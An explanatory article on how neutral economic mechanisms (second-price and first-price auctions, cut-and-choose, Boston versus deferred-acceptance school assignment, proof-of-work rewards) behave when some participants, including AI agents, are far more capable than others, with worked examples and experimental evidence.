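# Neutral mechanisms when some participants are far more capable than others

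## What does a neutral mechanism promise, and what does it assume about its participants?

In economics and game theory, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns what people submit (bids, votes, reports) into an outcome, together with the incentives those rules create. Auctions, elections and patent systems are all mechanisms. A mechanism is neutral if it treats participants according to what they submit, not who they are. Neutral rules are useful when strangers must deal with one another without much trust, and economists have proved many results about what such rules can guarantee. But the proofs usually assume that every participant makes the best possible choice from a fixed list of moves, so no participant can out-think the rest.

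A neutral rule can produce very unequal results when its participants have unequal resources. In January 2020, Ethereum, a public ledger with its own currency (ether, or ETH), paid 2 ETH to anyone who added a block of transactions. To add a block, a participant, or "miner", had to win a race between computers to solve a numerical puzzle, a system called proof of work. A miner's chance of winning was proportional to its computing power. If one miner had a single machine and another had 10,000 identical machines in a warehouse with cheap electricity, the rule would offer both the same 2 ETH per block. The warehouse's owner could still expect 10,000 times the income, at a lower cost per block, while following the rule.

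Here the gap is in hardware, but it could also be in foresight, in the ability to find moves nobody else has thought of, or in sheer numbers. AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) may create all of these gaps. The question is which guarantees of neutral rules still hold when the gap is large, how the others fail, and how identical rules can give most of the gains to the most capable participants.

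### The basic terms

Leonid Hurwicz, who began the theory of mechanism design, described a mechanism in 1960 as a game of messages. As the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) recounts his definition, participants send messages, and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every possible collection of them. That gives a precise test for neutrality: swap the messages of two participants, and their outcomes should change places while everything else stays put. An auction that sells to the highest bidder passes. A committee whose chair breaks ties fails, because it matters which ballot is the chair's. (Social choice theorists usually call this property anonymity and keep "neutrality" for the equal treatment of candidates.)

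A dominant strategy is a choice that is at least as good for you as any other, whatever the other participants do. In a majority vote between two candidates, voting for the one you prefer is dominant, because voting for the other can never help you, however the others vote. A mechanism is strategy-proof if reporting your true preferences is a dominant strategy.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the choices of the others. Everybody driving on the right is an equilibrium, because no driver gains by switching sides alone. Everybody driving on the left is another, so a driver choosing a side has to know which one the others are using.

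Incentive compatibility means that honest participation is in each participant's own interest. In its strong form, strategy-proofness, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that no alternative serves a participant better, whatever the others do. The weak form is an equilibrium guarantee. For example, a city might send two inspectors separately to the same bridge and pay them only if their reports agree. Honesty is each inspector's best choice if the other is honest, but they also get paid if they agree beforehand to write "sound" whatever they find. The guarantee therefore holds only if all participants choose best responses to one another and, in this case, settle on the honest equilibrium. A dominant strategy needs neither condition, which matters a great deal when other participants are far more capable.

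### Credible neutrality

*Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle* (Buterin, 2020), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, is the best-known argument for neutral rules in software. It defines a mechanism as credibly neutral if an outsider can easily see, just from its design, that it does not discriminate for or against specific people. "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH" meets this definition, but giving Bob 1,000 coins because he has written a lot of useful code does not, however much he deserves them. Buterin uses credible neutrality to explain why people object when a government spends 5% of GDP on chosen projects or industries, yet many of the same people accept the far larger reallocations that come with enforcing property rights. He likewise uses it to explain why people object when a blockchain's developers give coins to recipients of their choice, but accept that proof of work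 gives billions of dollars to miners. In his view, people accept property rights and mining because both run on credibly neutral rules.

The word "credibly" carries much of the argument. People stay with a shared system only while they expect others to stay, so each of them has to see that the rules are fair and also see that everyone else sees it. From this Buterin derives four design rules:

- Write no specific people or specific outcomes into the mechanism.
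- Publish the code, and let anyone verify that it runs as published.
- Keep it simple. With fifty interacting parameters a designer can probably find settings that produce whatever result he wants, and with one or two this is much harder.
- Change it seldom, because every change gives the designer a fresh chance to favour friends whose circumstances he now knows.

All four restrain the designer but not the participants. Buterin defines a neutral mechanism as one that treats everyone fairly "to the extent that it's possible" in a world where people's capabilities and needs differ so much. Neutrality, he writes, "is never total". For example, block rewards favour people with access to hardware and cheap electricity, and capitalism favours the wealthy and concentrated interests. He also concedes that simple rules can still privilege very broad groups, such as "the rich", though they make it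 hard to target a narrow one. The most capable participants would be another broad group, and a mechanism could favour them without its designer intending it.

The public, simple and stable rules that Buterin recommends are easy for an ordinary person to check, but they also give a very capable participant a fixed target to study for as long as it likes. Buterin expects it to be "a particular challenge" to keep rules both open and resistant to attack. He also calls it a fallacy to reject everything that isn't completely neutral, and he allows that a credibly neutral mechanism can be terrible, as critics often say of patents.

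### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who calls rules fair may mean that they do not discriminate, that nobody gains by manipulating them, or that the outcomes are evenly spread. The name-swapping test establishes only the first.

An example in the Nobel Prize's explainer shows that a neutral mechanism can still reward misreporting. Erika owns a piano, Peter might buy it, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. They name their prices at the same time, and if Peter's is higher, the piano sells at the midpoint. The rule favors neither of them, but if Erika asks for slightly more than the piano is worth to her, she loses only the sales on which she would have made almost nothing and gets a better price on all the others. Peter gains in the same way by naming slightly less than it is worth to him. The difficulty extends beyond this rule. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite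 proved in 1983 that in a setting like this, no mechanism with voluntary participation can realize all the gains from trade.

Now suppose that only Peter has worked this out. Let each person's valuation be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1,000 euros, and let Erika honestly name hers. If the piano is worth *y* to Peter and he names *b*, his expected gain is proportional to *by* − ¾*b*², which is largest when *b* is two thirds of *y*. Averaging over all valuations gives the expected gain of each party:

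| How they play | Erika | Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | €83 | €83 |
| Both shade their prices (best equilibrium) | €70 | €70 |
| Only Peter shades his price | €37 | €111 |

Two honest traders split the surplus (what the parties gain from the deal compared with not trading) equally. Two cunning traders also split it equally, but some worthwhile sales fall through. When a cunning trader deals with an honest one, the same rule gives the cunning one three quarters of the surplus. Neutral rules can therefore reward manipulation, most of all when the other side is honest.

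The conflict is more severe in voting. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if a voting rule uses no chance, can produce three or more different winners, and lets voters rank the candidates in any order, then either one voter dictates the result or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. A dictatorship fails the name-swapping test, so every neutral rule of this kind can be manipulated.

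Neutral rules also do not spread outcomes evenly, as the warehouse full of machines shows. This is true even when participants cannot gain from manipulation. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, honest bidding is a dominant strategy, but a bidder who values every lot most can still win them all. Equal access to tools does not guarantee equal results either. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue that people with formally equal access to AI agents may benefit very unequally, because they differ in the skills and knowledge needed to turn an agent's output into something valuable.

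### What the models assume

A guarantee about a mechanism is a theorem about a model, which must specify what the participants are and what they can do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), the mathematical description of a game specifies at least a finite set of players, each player's feasible options, and each player's preferences over the outcomes. The encyclopedia's article *Game Theory* gives two further standard assumptions: the players are rational, and the structure of the game is common knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on). A capability asymmetry, or large gap in what participants can do, makes these assumptions less likely to hold in four ways.

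Textbook theory assumes that all participants are highly capable. In the standard analysis of games with private information, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, all players choose optimally given what they know, and none considers that an opponent might not. When a person faces a much better planner, the person breaks this assumption. Equilibrium also depends on correct expectations. The encyclopedia describes a game in which two players each earn 2 if they coordinate on one pair of actions, 1 if they coordinate on another, and nothing otherwise. If each is certain of the other's choice and both are wrong, each plays a best response to the choice they expect, but both can end up with nothing.

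*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a paper on AI agents built from language models, represents limited foresight with an agent that evaluates every contingency correctly up to a certain number of steps ahead and may go wrong beyond that. If one participant can look three steps ahead and another can look ten, only the second can see a trap that closes on the fifth step. Some protections depend on no participant being able to look far enough ahead, because they rely on profitable manipulations being hard to compute.

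A proof that no bid beats an honest bid only compares bids with other bids. It does not cover a participant who knocks the auctioneer's server offline a minute before closing, or who discovers that the software accepts an order for a negative quantity. An exploit is a move that the rules as written allow but their designers did not intend. The negative order would be an exploit if whatever the software accepts counts as allowed by the rules. The model includes only the options its designers thought of, so an agent that searches more widely than they did may be playing a different game from the one in the theorem.

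**Multiplication and coordination.** The model also assumes a fixed number of separate players. Under another rule that Buterin offers as credibly neutral, any post that five people flag as bad disappears from view, so an actor with five accounts can hide any post. Computer scientists call participation under many identities a Sybil attack. A group can also act as one, and strategy-proofness protects only against manipulation by individuals, not by coalitions. Sharp and colleagues regard numbers as a source of advantage separate from the quality of any single agent, and compare running many agents in parallel to directing a workforce. They add that near-identical agents tend to duplicate one another's work, so the returns may fall off quickly. This may limit the advantage when participants compete to solve a problem, but not when the mechanism simply counts participants. Buterin would accept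 a central authority that checks which accounts belong to unique humans, as an imperfectly neutral stopgap.

*The Deterministic Horizon* describes classical mechanism design as assuming that participants have fixed "types" (private characteristics, such as how much they value the item), drawn from a known distribution. In such a model, winning one round doesn't make a participant stronger in the next. Miners, however, can become stronger by spending their rewards on more machines, so a rule that is neutral in each round may still produce heavy concentration over many rounds.

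### How far AI agents had come by late 2026

How much of this is a practical worry depends on how capable the agents are, and by late 2026 measured progress varied by type of task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human would need. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this length doubled every four months on METR's original chart. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving quickly on work that a computer can check, such as coding. But when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than humans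 at scoring philosophical arguments.

Earlier that month METR had reported on a review of internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main estimate, which is that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the benchmarks mislead in any case. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where real work is messier and agents manage far shorter tasks than forecasts based on METR's chart imply.

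For mechanisms, the unevenness of models' abilities may matter more than their average level. An auction, an exchange or a ledger has explicit rules and produces a score immediately, so it resembles the checkable tasks that models do best much more than the judgement calls on which they still lag. Agents could plausibly become formidable bidders well before they become good research directors.

Capability gaps can also arise between AI agents, since many people will take part through agents of their own, and some of those agents will be more capable than others. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that the weaker agent predictably loses in negotiations, but leaves open whether this is worse than existing inequalities. It also predicts that agents will weaken online platforms' current hold over their users. Sharp and colleagues also expect that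 cheap and capable agents, if they spread widely, could give ordinary people expertise that only the well-off can now buy.

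## Which guarantees hold however capable the others are?

The guarantees most likely to hold against a much more capable opponent are those that require the fewest assumptions about how the other participants behave. A dominant strategy and a floor, the least that a participant can secure by their own choice, both require none, though the floor may be low. An equilibrium guarantee holds only if everyone responds well to everyone else.

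### A bid that no rival can make wrong

The economist William Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), argued that in a second-price auction with sealed bids, where the winner pays only the second-highest bid, each bidder should simply bid what the item is worth to them. Suppose a painting is worth 100 euros to Maria, and she is considering bids of 80, 100 and 120. The only thing that matters about her rivals is the highest bid among them:

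| Highest rival bid | Maria bids 80 | Maria bids 100 | Maria bids 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80 (say 70) | Wins, gains 30 | Wins, gains 30 | Wins, gains 30 |
| 80 to 100 (say 90) | Misses out, 0 | Wins, gains 10 | Wins, gains 10 |
| 100 to 120 (say 110) | Misses out, 0 | Misses out, 0 | Wins, loses 10 |
| Above 120 | Misses out, 0 | Misses out, 0 | Misses out, 0 |

A rival's bid sets the price, so bidding 80 instead of 100 doesn't lower what Maria pays. If the highest rival bid is 90, a bid of 80 loses her a painting she could have bought at that price. Bidding 120 wins her extra auctions, but only ones in which she pays more than the 100 the painting is worth to her. The same reasoning works for any other bid, so bidding 100 is never worse than the alternatives.

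Maria's best bid is 100 whether the rival's bid of 90 was a guess or came from an AI agent that modelled every bidder in the room. Vickrey thought one of the method's main advantages was that each bidder can ignore the rest of the market and work out only what the item is worth to them, "at a considerable saving in mental strain". Ordinary open auctions, in which bidders keep raising the price, have the same property. As the economist David Lucking-Reiley explains, a bidder's dominant strategy there is to stay in until the price reaches her maximum and then drop out.

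Bidding 100 also guarantees that Maria won't end up worse off, since she never pays more than the painting is worth to her, but it doesn't guarantee her any gain. If her rival bids 99 instead of 60, her gain drops from 40 to 1, and no other bid would have helped. A dominant strategy gives her the best result available whatever the others do, but that result may still be poor.

Dominant strategies are also rare. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules them out for most neutral voting rules, and people often fail to use them where they exist. Weaker players therefore need other guarantees too.

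### Breaking even against a stronger player

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is an example if the loser of each round pays the winner 1 euro. It has no dominant strategy, because every move loses to some other move. Suppose Maria picks her move by rolling a die, so that each has a one-in-three chance. Whatever her opponent plays, she wins a third of the time, loses a third of the time and ties the rest, so her average gain is ⅓ × 1 − ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 = 0. Her opponent can know her method and still not profit on average, unless he can predict the die.

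John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves has a value, also called its minimax value. One player can choose a mix of moves that averages at least this value against any opponent, and the other can choose a mix that prevents the first from averaging more. A neutral game must have a value of zero. Otherwise one player could secure an average profit, and because the game is neutral, the other could too, but they can't both profit in a zero-sum game. So every neutral game of this kind has a strategy that lets the weaker player at least break even on average.

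Against weak opponents, the die still only breaks even. If Maria's opponent always played rock, she could win every round with paper. But once she starts adapting to him, she becomes predictable, and he may have planted the pattern she is adapting to.

A floor can also exist when nobody knows how to secure it. A match of two chess games in which each player has White once is neutral and zero-sum, so in theory some strategy at least ties the match, on average, against any chess program. Nobody knows that strategy, and the best human players lose to the best programs. A floor is therefore useful to a weaker participant only if the strategy that secures it is simple enough to find and carry out, as rolling a die and bidding your own value are.

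### Half the cake, and the rest of it

In cut-and-choose, Alice cuts a cake into two pieces and Bob takes the one he prefers. Alice can secure half of the cake's value by making the pieces worth the same to her. Bob can secure half by taking the piece he likes better. Because their roles differ, the rule is neutral only if something like a coin toss decides who cuts.

Suppose a cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. Alice values each half at 10, while Bob values the chocolate half at 20 and the vanilla half at 0. If Alice cuts the cake without knowing Bob's tastes, she might separate the flavours. Bob would then get 20 out of 20 by taking the chocolate, and Alice would get 10 out of 20. *Better Ways to Cut a Cake* (Brams, Jones and Klamler, 2007) points out that a cutter who doesn't know the chooser's preferences gets exactly 50%, while the chooser can generally get more.

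Now suppose Alice knows what Bob likes. She puts 51% of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. The first piece is worth 10.2 to Bob and the second 9.8, so he takes the first. Alice keeps all of the vanilla and 49% of the chocolate, a piece worth 14.9 to her.

| Division | Alice (out of 20) | Bob (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is ignorant and separates the flavours | 10 | 20 |
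| Alice knows Bob's tastes | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| An even split (Bob gets two thirds of the chocolate) | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Both floors hold in every row. The rows differ in who gets the surplus, meaning anything beyond the 10 that each can secure alone. When Alice knows Bob's tastes, she takes nearly all of it, and she can get as close as she likes to 15 by cutting closer to 50% of the chocolate. Bob may not notice that anything has gone wrong, because he got the better piece by his own tastes.

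*Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* (Brânzei and Phillips, 2026) defines a cutter's "Stackelberg value" as the most she can get when fully informed. When she gets it, the chooser receives exactly half the cake by his own valuation. The paper also shows how extra cuts help her. If Alice, the cutter, values the two ends of a cake and Bob values the middle, a single cut forces her to give up one end, but with two cuts she can offer him the middle and keep both ends. In one of the paper's examples, a cutter who values every part equally gets five eighths of the cake with two cuts, while the chooser still gets half. A stronger player with more moves available can therefore take more of the surplus without reducing the weaker player's guaranteed half.

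Alice can start without knowing Bob's tastes and learn them from his choices if they divide the same kind of cake many times. *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) shows that a chooser who always takes his favourite piece reveals his preferences. Bob's midpoint is the point that splits the cake into two pieces of equal value to him, and each choice shows Alice which side of her cut it lies on. She can therefore halve the remaining range each time, and after ten cakes she knows his midpoint to within about a thousandth of the cake. From then on Bob gets a piece worth about half the cake to him, and she gets the rest. He can hide his preferences by choosing less predictably, but he may get less cake as a result.

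Other rules divide the surplus differently. Brams and colleagues propose a "surplus procedure", which gives each person a certain proportion of the surplus as that person values it. A designer who wants to protect weaker participants therefore has to decide how high to set the floor, which is all that cut-and-choose settles, and also who gets the surplus above it.

### When the right bid depends on the rival

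In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid. If Maria bids 100 for a painting worth 100 to her, she gains nothing even if she wins, so she should bid less. How much less depends on her rivals' highest bid. If it will be 60, she wants to bid 61, and if it will be 90, she wants to bid 91.

Vickrey worked out the equilibrium for a simple case in which each bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range they all know. With *N* bidders, each should bid (*N* − 1)/*N* of their value, which is half when there are two. But this is the right bid for Maria only if her rival follows the same formula and knows no more about her than she knows about him.

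Suppose that the range is 0 to 100 euros, that Maria follows the formula, and that her only rival can predict her bid exactly. If the painting is worth 80 to her, she bids 40. A rival who values it at 60 can then bid 41 and gain 19, even though Maria wanted it more. In a second-price auction the same prediction would be useless to him. He would have to bid more than 80 to win, and he would then pay 80 for something worth 60 to him. Averaging over all possible values gives:

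| Auction | Maria's gain | Rival's gain | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, both follow the formula | €16.7 | €16.7 | €33.3 |
| First-price, rival predicts Maria's bid | €8.3 | €29.2 | €25.0 |
| Second-price, both bid honestly | €16.7 | €16.7 | €33.3 |

Knowing about the prediction wouldn't help Maria. If her rival tops every bid below his own value, a bid of *b* wins with probability *b*/100. Her expected gain is then proportional to (*v* − *b*)*b*, where *v* is her value, and this is still largest when she bids half of *v*. She already bids that amount, and she still loses half of her expected gain.

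Vickrey showed that first-price auctions are strategically the same as Dutch auctions, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it. He guessed that both would work reasonably well among similar and sophisticated bidders, but expected them to allocate items badly when bidders differ a lot in what they know or when some can't work out the equilibrium. An auction between people and much more capable agents fits the second case.

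### Rules that work whatever people believe

Vickrey's formula assumes that participants share the same correct probabilities about one another's values and all know that they share them. Much of mechanism design relies on similar assumptions. The economist Robert Wilson criticized this in 1987, arguing that game theory would become realistic only by repeatedly weakening such assumptions, as Bergemann and Morris recount in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (2012). These assumptions are especially doubtful when one participant has far more data than the others, or is far better at drawing conclusions from it.

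Robust mechanism design is the study of rules that work whatever participants believe about one another. In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) showed that if a goal picks out a single outcome for each combination of preferences, a designer can achieve it under every possible set of beliefs exactly when some rule makes honesty "ex post" optimal. This means that if the others are honest, no participant would regret being honest, even after learning everything the others knew.

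With private values, where an item's value to Maria doesn't depend on what anyone else knows, this is the same as a dominant strategy. Maria cares only about what her rivals report, not whether their reports are true, and any report a rival could make would be the honest report of some possible rival. So if honesty is her best choice against all honest rivals, it is also her best choice against rivals who lie.

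This result means that if designers want an auction with private values to work whatever the bidders believe, they have to give each bidder a dominant strategy. The equivalence can fail when the designer would accept any of several outcomes, including in some cases where payments have to balance.

Sellers may still have reason to prefer a rule that depends on beliefs. Bergemann and Morris describe 2006 work by Hanming Fang and Morris in which each bidder gets a noisy hint of the rival's value, and neither the first-price nor the second-price auction reliably raises more money. The seller in the table above lost €8.3 because of the rival's predictions, but sellers don't always lose money this way.

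Honesty becomes harder to protect when values depend on other people's information, as when a rival's geological survey bears on what an oil field is worth to you. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, study a public good that everyone pays for and uses. Each participant has a private signal between 0 and 1, and values the good at their own signal plus γ times the sum of everyone else's. When γ is 0, values are private and honesty is dominant. When γ is above 0, a participant's best report is

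own signal + γ × (the others' true signals − the others' reported signals).

If γ is ½ and the only other participant understates her signal by 0.4, your best reply is to overstate yours by 0.2. Honesty is your best reply only if she is honest too, and a less capable participant often won't be able to tell whether she is.

Bergemann and Morris find that truthful reports can still be the only ones rational participants send if γ is less than 1/(*I* − 1), where *I* is the number of participants. They first rule out every report that no rational participant would send, then the reports that would make sense only if somebody else sent one of those, and so on. Each round multiplies the largest possible lie by γ(*I* − 1). With two participants and γ at ½, the largest lie shrinks to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, until only the truth is left. With eleven participants, γ would have to be below 0.1.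 Nobody needs correct beliefs about the others' signals, but everyone must be rational, know that the others are rational, and keep reasoning for many rounds. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect a person who stops after one round against an agent that keeps going.

### What a floor leaves open

A floor can stop a cleverer rival from tricking Maria, but a richer one can still outbid her. Suppose a gallery's agent can earn 150 euros from every painting it buys. It bids 150 each time, and Maria bids 100. Bidding 100 remains her dominant strategy and she never loses money, but she never gets a painting. Vickrey admitted a related problem with another of his schemes, which would have made honest reports the best choice for suppliers of a commodity. It would have paid larger suppliers a higher average price than their smaller competitors.

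The second-price proof also assumes that Maria knows what the painting is worth to her. Suppose instead that she and another ordinary buyer both want to resell it, and that it will sell for either 60 or 140, with equal probability. Both bid their honest estimate of 100, while an agent knows the resale price and bids that. If the price is 140, the agent wins the painting for 100 and makes 40. If it is 60, one of the ordinary buyers wins, pays the other's bid of 100, and loses 40. Maria therefore loses 10 on average by bidding her honest estimate. She can make sure she doesn't lose money by bidding 60, but then she would never win against these rivals.

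Finally, the guarantee holds only under the proof's assumptions. The table of Maria's bids holds her rivals' bids fixed while hers varies. If the seller can open her envelope first, he can see her bid of 100 and add a fake one of 99. She still doesn't lose money, but honesty is no longer her best choice. If her real rivals had all bid below 79, she could have bid 80, the seller would have added a fake bid of 79, and she would have paid 20 less. To prevent this, Vickrey suggested that a trustworthy third party certify all the bids and hand them over together. He also had to assume that bidders don't collude.

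Forecasting rivals' bids is pointless in a single second-price auction, but it can become profitable when even an honest seller offers identical items one at a time. Vickrey considered two such items sold in sequence to bidders who each want only one. A bidder who loses the first auction can try for the second, so bidders should bid less than their full value in the first. With five bidders whose values are spread evenly over a known range, someone who values the item at 100 should bid only 75 in the first auction. The right bid depends on what the other bidders are like and what they will do.

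## Do manipulation-proof rules protect unsophisticated people in practice?

A dominant strategy protects Maria only if she uses it, and she may not realise that honest bidding is her best choice. Whether manipulation-proof rules help people like her therefore depends on how people actually behave under them. School choice offers some of the best evidence, because families differ greatly in how strategically they fill in the forms, and because Boston replaced a rule that rewarded strategy with one that doesn't.

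### Two ways to assign school places

In school choice, families rank schools and a central office assigns the seats. Each school has a priority order for pupils, which usually favours those who have a sibling there or live nearby and breaks ties by lottery. School choice isn't strictly neutral, because these priorities treat pupils differently, but both rules below otherwise use only the rankings that families submit.

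Boston used immediate acceptance, also called the Boston mechanism, from 1999 to 2005. It works like this:

1. Each school considers only the pupils who listed it first, and gives them seats in priority order until it runs out of seats or applicants. These places are final.
2. Each school with seats left considers the remaining pupils who listed it second, and again gives out final places in priority order.
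3. The process continues down the lists until every pupil has a place or has no schools left to try.

Under deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, no place is final until the end:

1. Each pupil applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
2. Each rejected pupil applies to the next school on their list. Schools compare the new applicants with those they already hold, keep the ones with the highest priority, and reject the others.
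3. When no school rejects anyone, the provisional places become final.

Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each, and Ines, Jonas and Karim all prefer A to B and B to C. Ines has the highest priority at A, followed by Jonas and then Karim. Jonas also outranks Karim at B. Karim can see that he has no chance at A, so he lists B first.

Under immediate acceptance, A takes Ines in the first round and B takes Karim, its only first-choice applicant. B, Jonas's second choice, is then full, so he ends up at C although he had a better claim to B than Karim did. Under deferred acceptance, B accepts Karim only provisionally. After A rejects Jonas, he applies to B, which keeps him and rejects Karim.

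| Rule and lists | Ines | Jonas | Karim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate acceptance, all honest | A | B | C |
| Immediate acceptance, Karim lists B first | A | C | B |
| Immediate acceptance, Jonas and Karim both list B first | A | B | C |
| Deferred acceptance, Karim lists B first | A | B | C |

Jonas could have protected himself under immediate acceptance by listing B first too. But if Ines had then moved to another city, he would have missed A, where he was next in line. Immediate acceptance makes him choose between trying for A and being safe at B. Deferred acceptance lets him do both, because a pupil who tries for A and fails still competes for B with full priority. Ranking schools honestly is therefore a dominant strategy for pupils, provided they can list as many schools as they like.

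### What strategic families gained

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) model immediate acceptance with sincere families, who always list their true preferences, and sophisticated families, who choose the best list given what everyone else submits. They show that being sincere amounts to losing priority, as happened to Jonas at B. An assignment is stable if no pupil would prefer a school that has a free seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. The equilibrium outcomes are exactly the assignments that would be stable if each sincere pupil ranked behind every sophisticated pupil at all schools except the sincere pupil's first choice.

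Pathak and Sönmez also prove that every sophisticated pupil does at least as well in the best equilibrium of immediate acceptance as under deferred acceptance. Other equilibria can exist, but in simulations with Boston's data the choice of equilibrium affected fewer than one pupil on average. If a sincere pupil becomes sophisticated, that pupil does no worse, and no pupil who was already sophisticated gains. Sophisticated families therefore have a reason to defend immediate acceptance. When Boston considered replacing it in 2005, the leader of the West Zone Parents Group told a public hearing, "Don't change the algorithm". The group had about 180 members, who met before admissions to discuss tactics.

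Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, looked for strategic behaviour in the lists that families submitted for 2001–02. School officials had doubted that there was much of it. But when the economists asked about the Lyndon, which the officials had named as the most popular elementary school, the officials said that of course not every family nearby ranked it first, because children couldn't get in without priority.

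The lists showed the same kind of calculation. The Lyndon appeared first on 151 pupils' lists and second on only 45. The Quincy, another popular school, appeared first on 187 and second on 35. Both schools filled up with first-choice applicants, so listing either one second was useless, and most families seem to have known it.

Other families listed two oversubscribed schools at the top. The study found 391 elementary applicants who did this and had no special priority at the first school, and 29% of them got no school on their list. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also looked at 159 elementary applicants who had listed more than one school and got none of them. They calculated that 64% would have won a place at a school on their list if they had deleted the oversubscribed schools from the top. Pupils without a place usually went to a nearby school with spare seats. These schools had lower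 test scores on average than the ones the pupils had asked for.

These figures are imprecise because nobody knows the families' true preferences, and some families may have taken risks because they had a private school as a backup. The calculation also changes one pupil's list at a time, but if all the families had followed the same advice, some would have competed for the same places. Still, many families lost places they could have had. The economists' case persuaded the city, and in July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted unanimously to adopt deferred acceptance.

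Basteck and Mantovani (2018), in *Cognitive ability and games of school choice*, tested the effect of the rule more directly in a laboratory experiment with 192 students. They measured participants' cognitive ability and had them compete for places at schools worth different amounts of money. Under immediate acceptance, lower-ability participants earned less and were over-represented at the worst school. Deferred acceptance narrowed the earnings gap and spread abilities more evenly across the schools.

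### Some sincere families preferred the old rule

The greater equality in that experiment came with lower average earnings than under immediate acceptance. One reason this can happen is that lists don't show how strongly pupils prefer one school to another. If one pupil slightly prefers A to B and another strongly prefers it, their honest lists are identical, and under deferred acceptance a lottery may have to decide who gets A. Under immediate acceptance, the first pupil may list B first to avoid the risk of missing both, which leaves A to the pupil who cares more. Another experimental paper, *Ex Ante Efficiency in School Choice Mechanisms*, finds that when pupils don't know each other's preferences and are otherwise in similar positions, honesty can be an equilibrium under immediate acceptance, with better overall results than under deferred acceptance.

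Immediate acceptance does not harm all sincere pupils. A sincere pupil whose favourite is school B gains priority there over sincere pupils who list it second. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) study large markets in which schools sort pupils into a few broad priority classes, as Boston did. They find that many sincere pupils can prefer immediate acceptance and many sophisticated ones deferred acceptance, as well as the reverse. Some groups may even benefit from being sincere if others know it, perhaps because strategic families then avoid competing for their favourite schools.

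These results weaken the claim that immediate acceptance always benefits strategic participants at the expense of sincere ones. But participants still need to strategize under this rule, and in *Aiding Applicants*, Basteck and Mantovani again find a substantial gap between people of higher and lower cognitive ability. They also think that immediate acceptance is sometimes better for everyone on average, and suggest that helping applicants may then be preferable to abandoning the rule. This matters in practice because many places have kept it. *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (2024) cites research on the use of some form of the rule in Barcelona, Beijing, Charlotte and Chinese college admissions.

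### People misreport even when honesty is best

Deferred acceptance makes honesty the best policy, but participants mostly didn't submit honest rankings of schools in an experiment by Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026). *Experimental School Choice with Parents* was the first experiment of its kind to use parents. The researchers put 324 parents and 216 students in groups of 18 that competed for 18 seats at seven schools. Participants earned £55 for a place at their top school and less for a place at any other. They knew their own priorities, the number of seats at each school, and how many people had each school as their favourite.

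Only 26% of the parents and 22% of the students listed the schools in their true order under deferred acceptance. The parents were about as honest under two other rules that, unlike deferred acceptance, can be manipulated for gain. Few of them had badly misunderstood the task, since 88% of all participants passed a comprehension quiz. Earlier experiments with deferred acceptance found honesty rates from 16% to over 90%, depending on the design, so 26% is on the low side.

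Misreporting also occurs when the stakes are much higher. The programme that matches new American doctors to hospitals uses a version of deferred acceptance. It isn't perfectly strategy-proof, but simulations suggest that only about one applicant in 10,000 could gain by misreporting, and the programme tells applicants to rank jobs honestly. Even so, 17% of surveyed applicants admitted submitting a dishonest list, as *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) recounts. When researchers paid medical students who had just been through the match to play it again in an experiment, 23% submitted dishonest lists.

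Neither figure proves that a real applicant lost anything, but university admissions provide clearer evidence of mistakes. Some admissions systems let students list the same degree programme twice, once with a scholarship and once without. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* reports that some students rank the version without a scholarship higher. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer found this in admissions to Israeli graduate psychology programmes, and Shorrer and Sóvágó found it in Hungarian university admissions. A student who does this can miss out on the scholarship and gains nothing in return.

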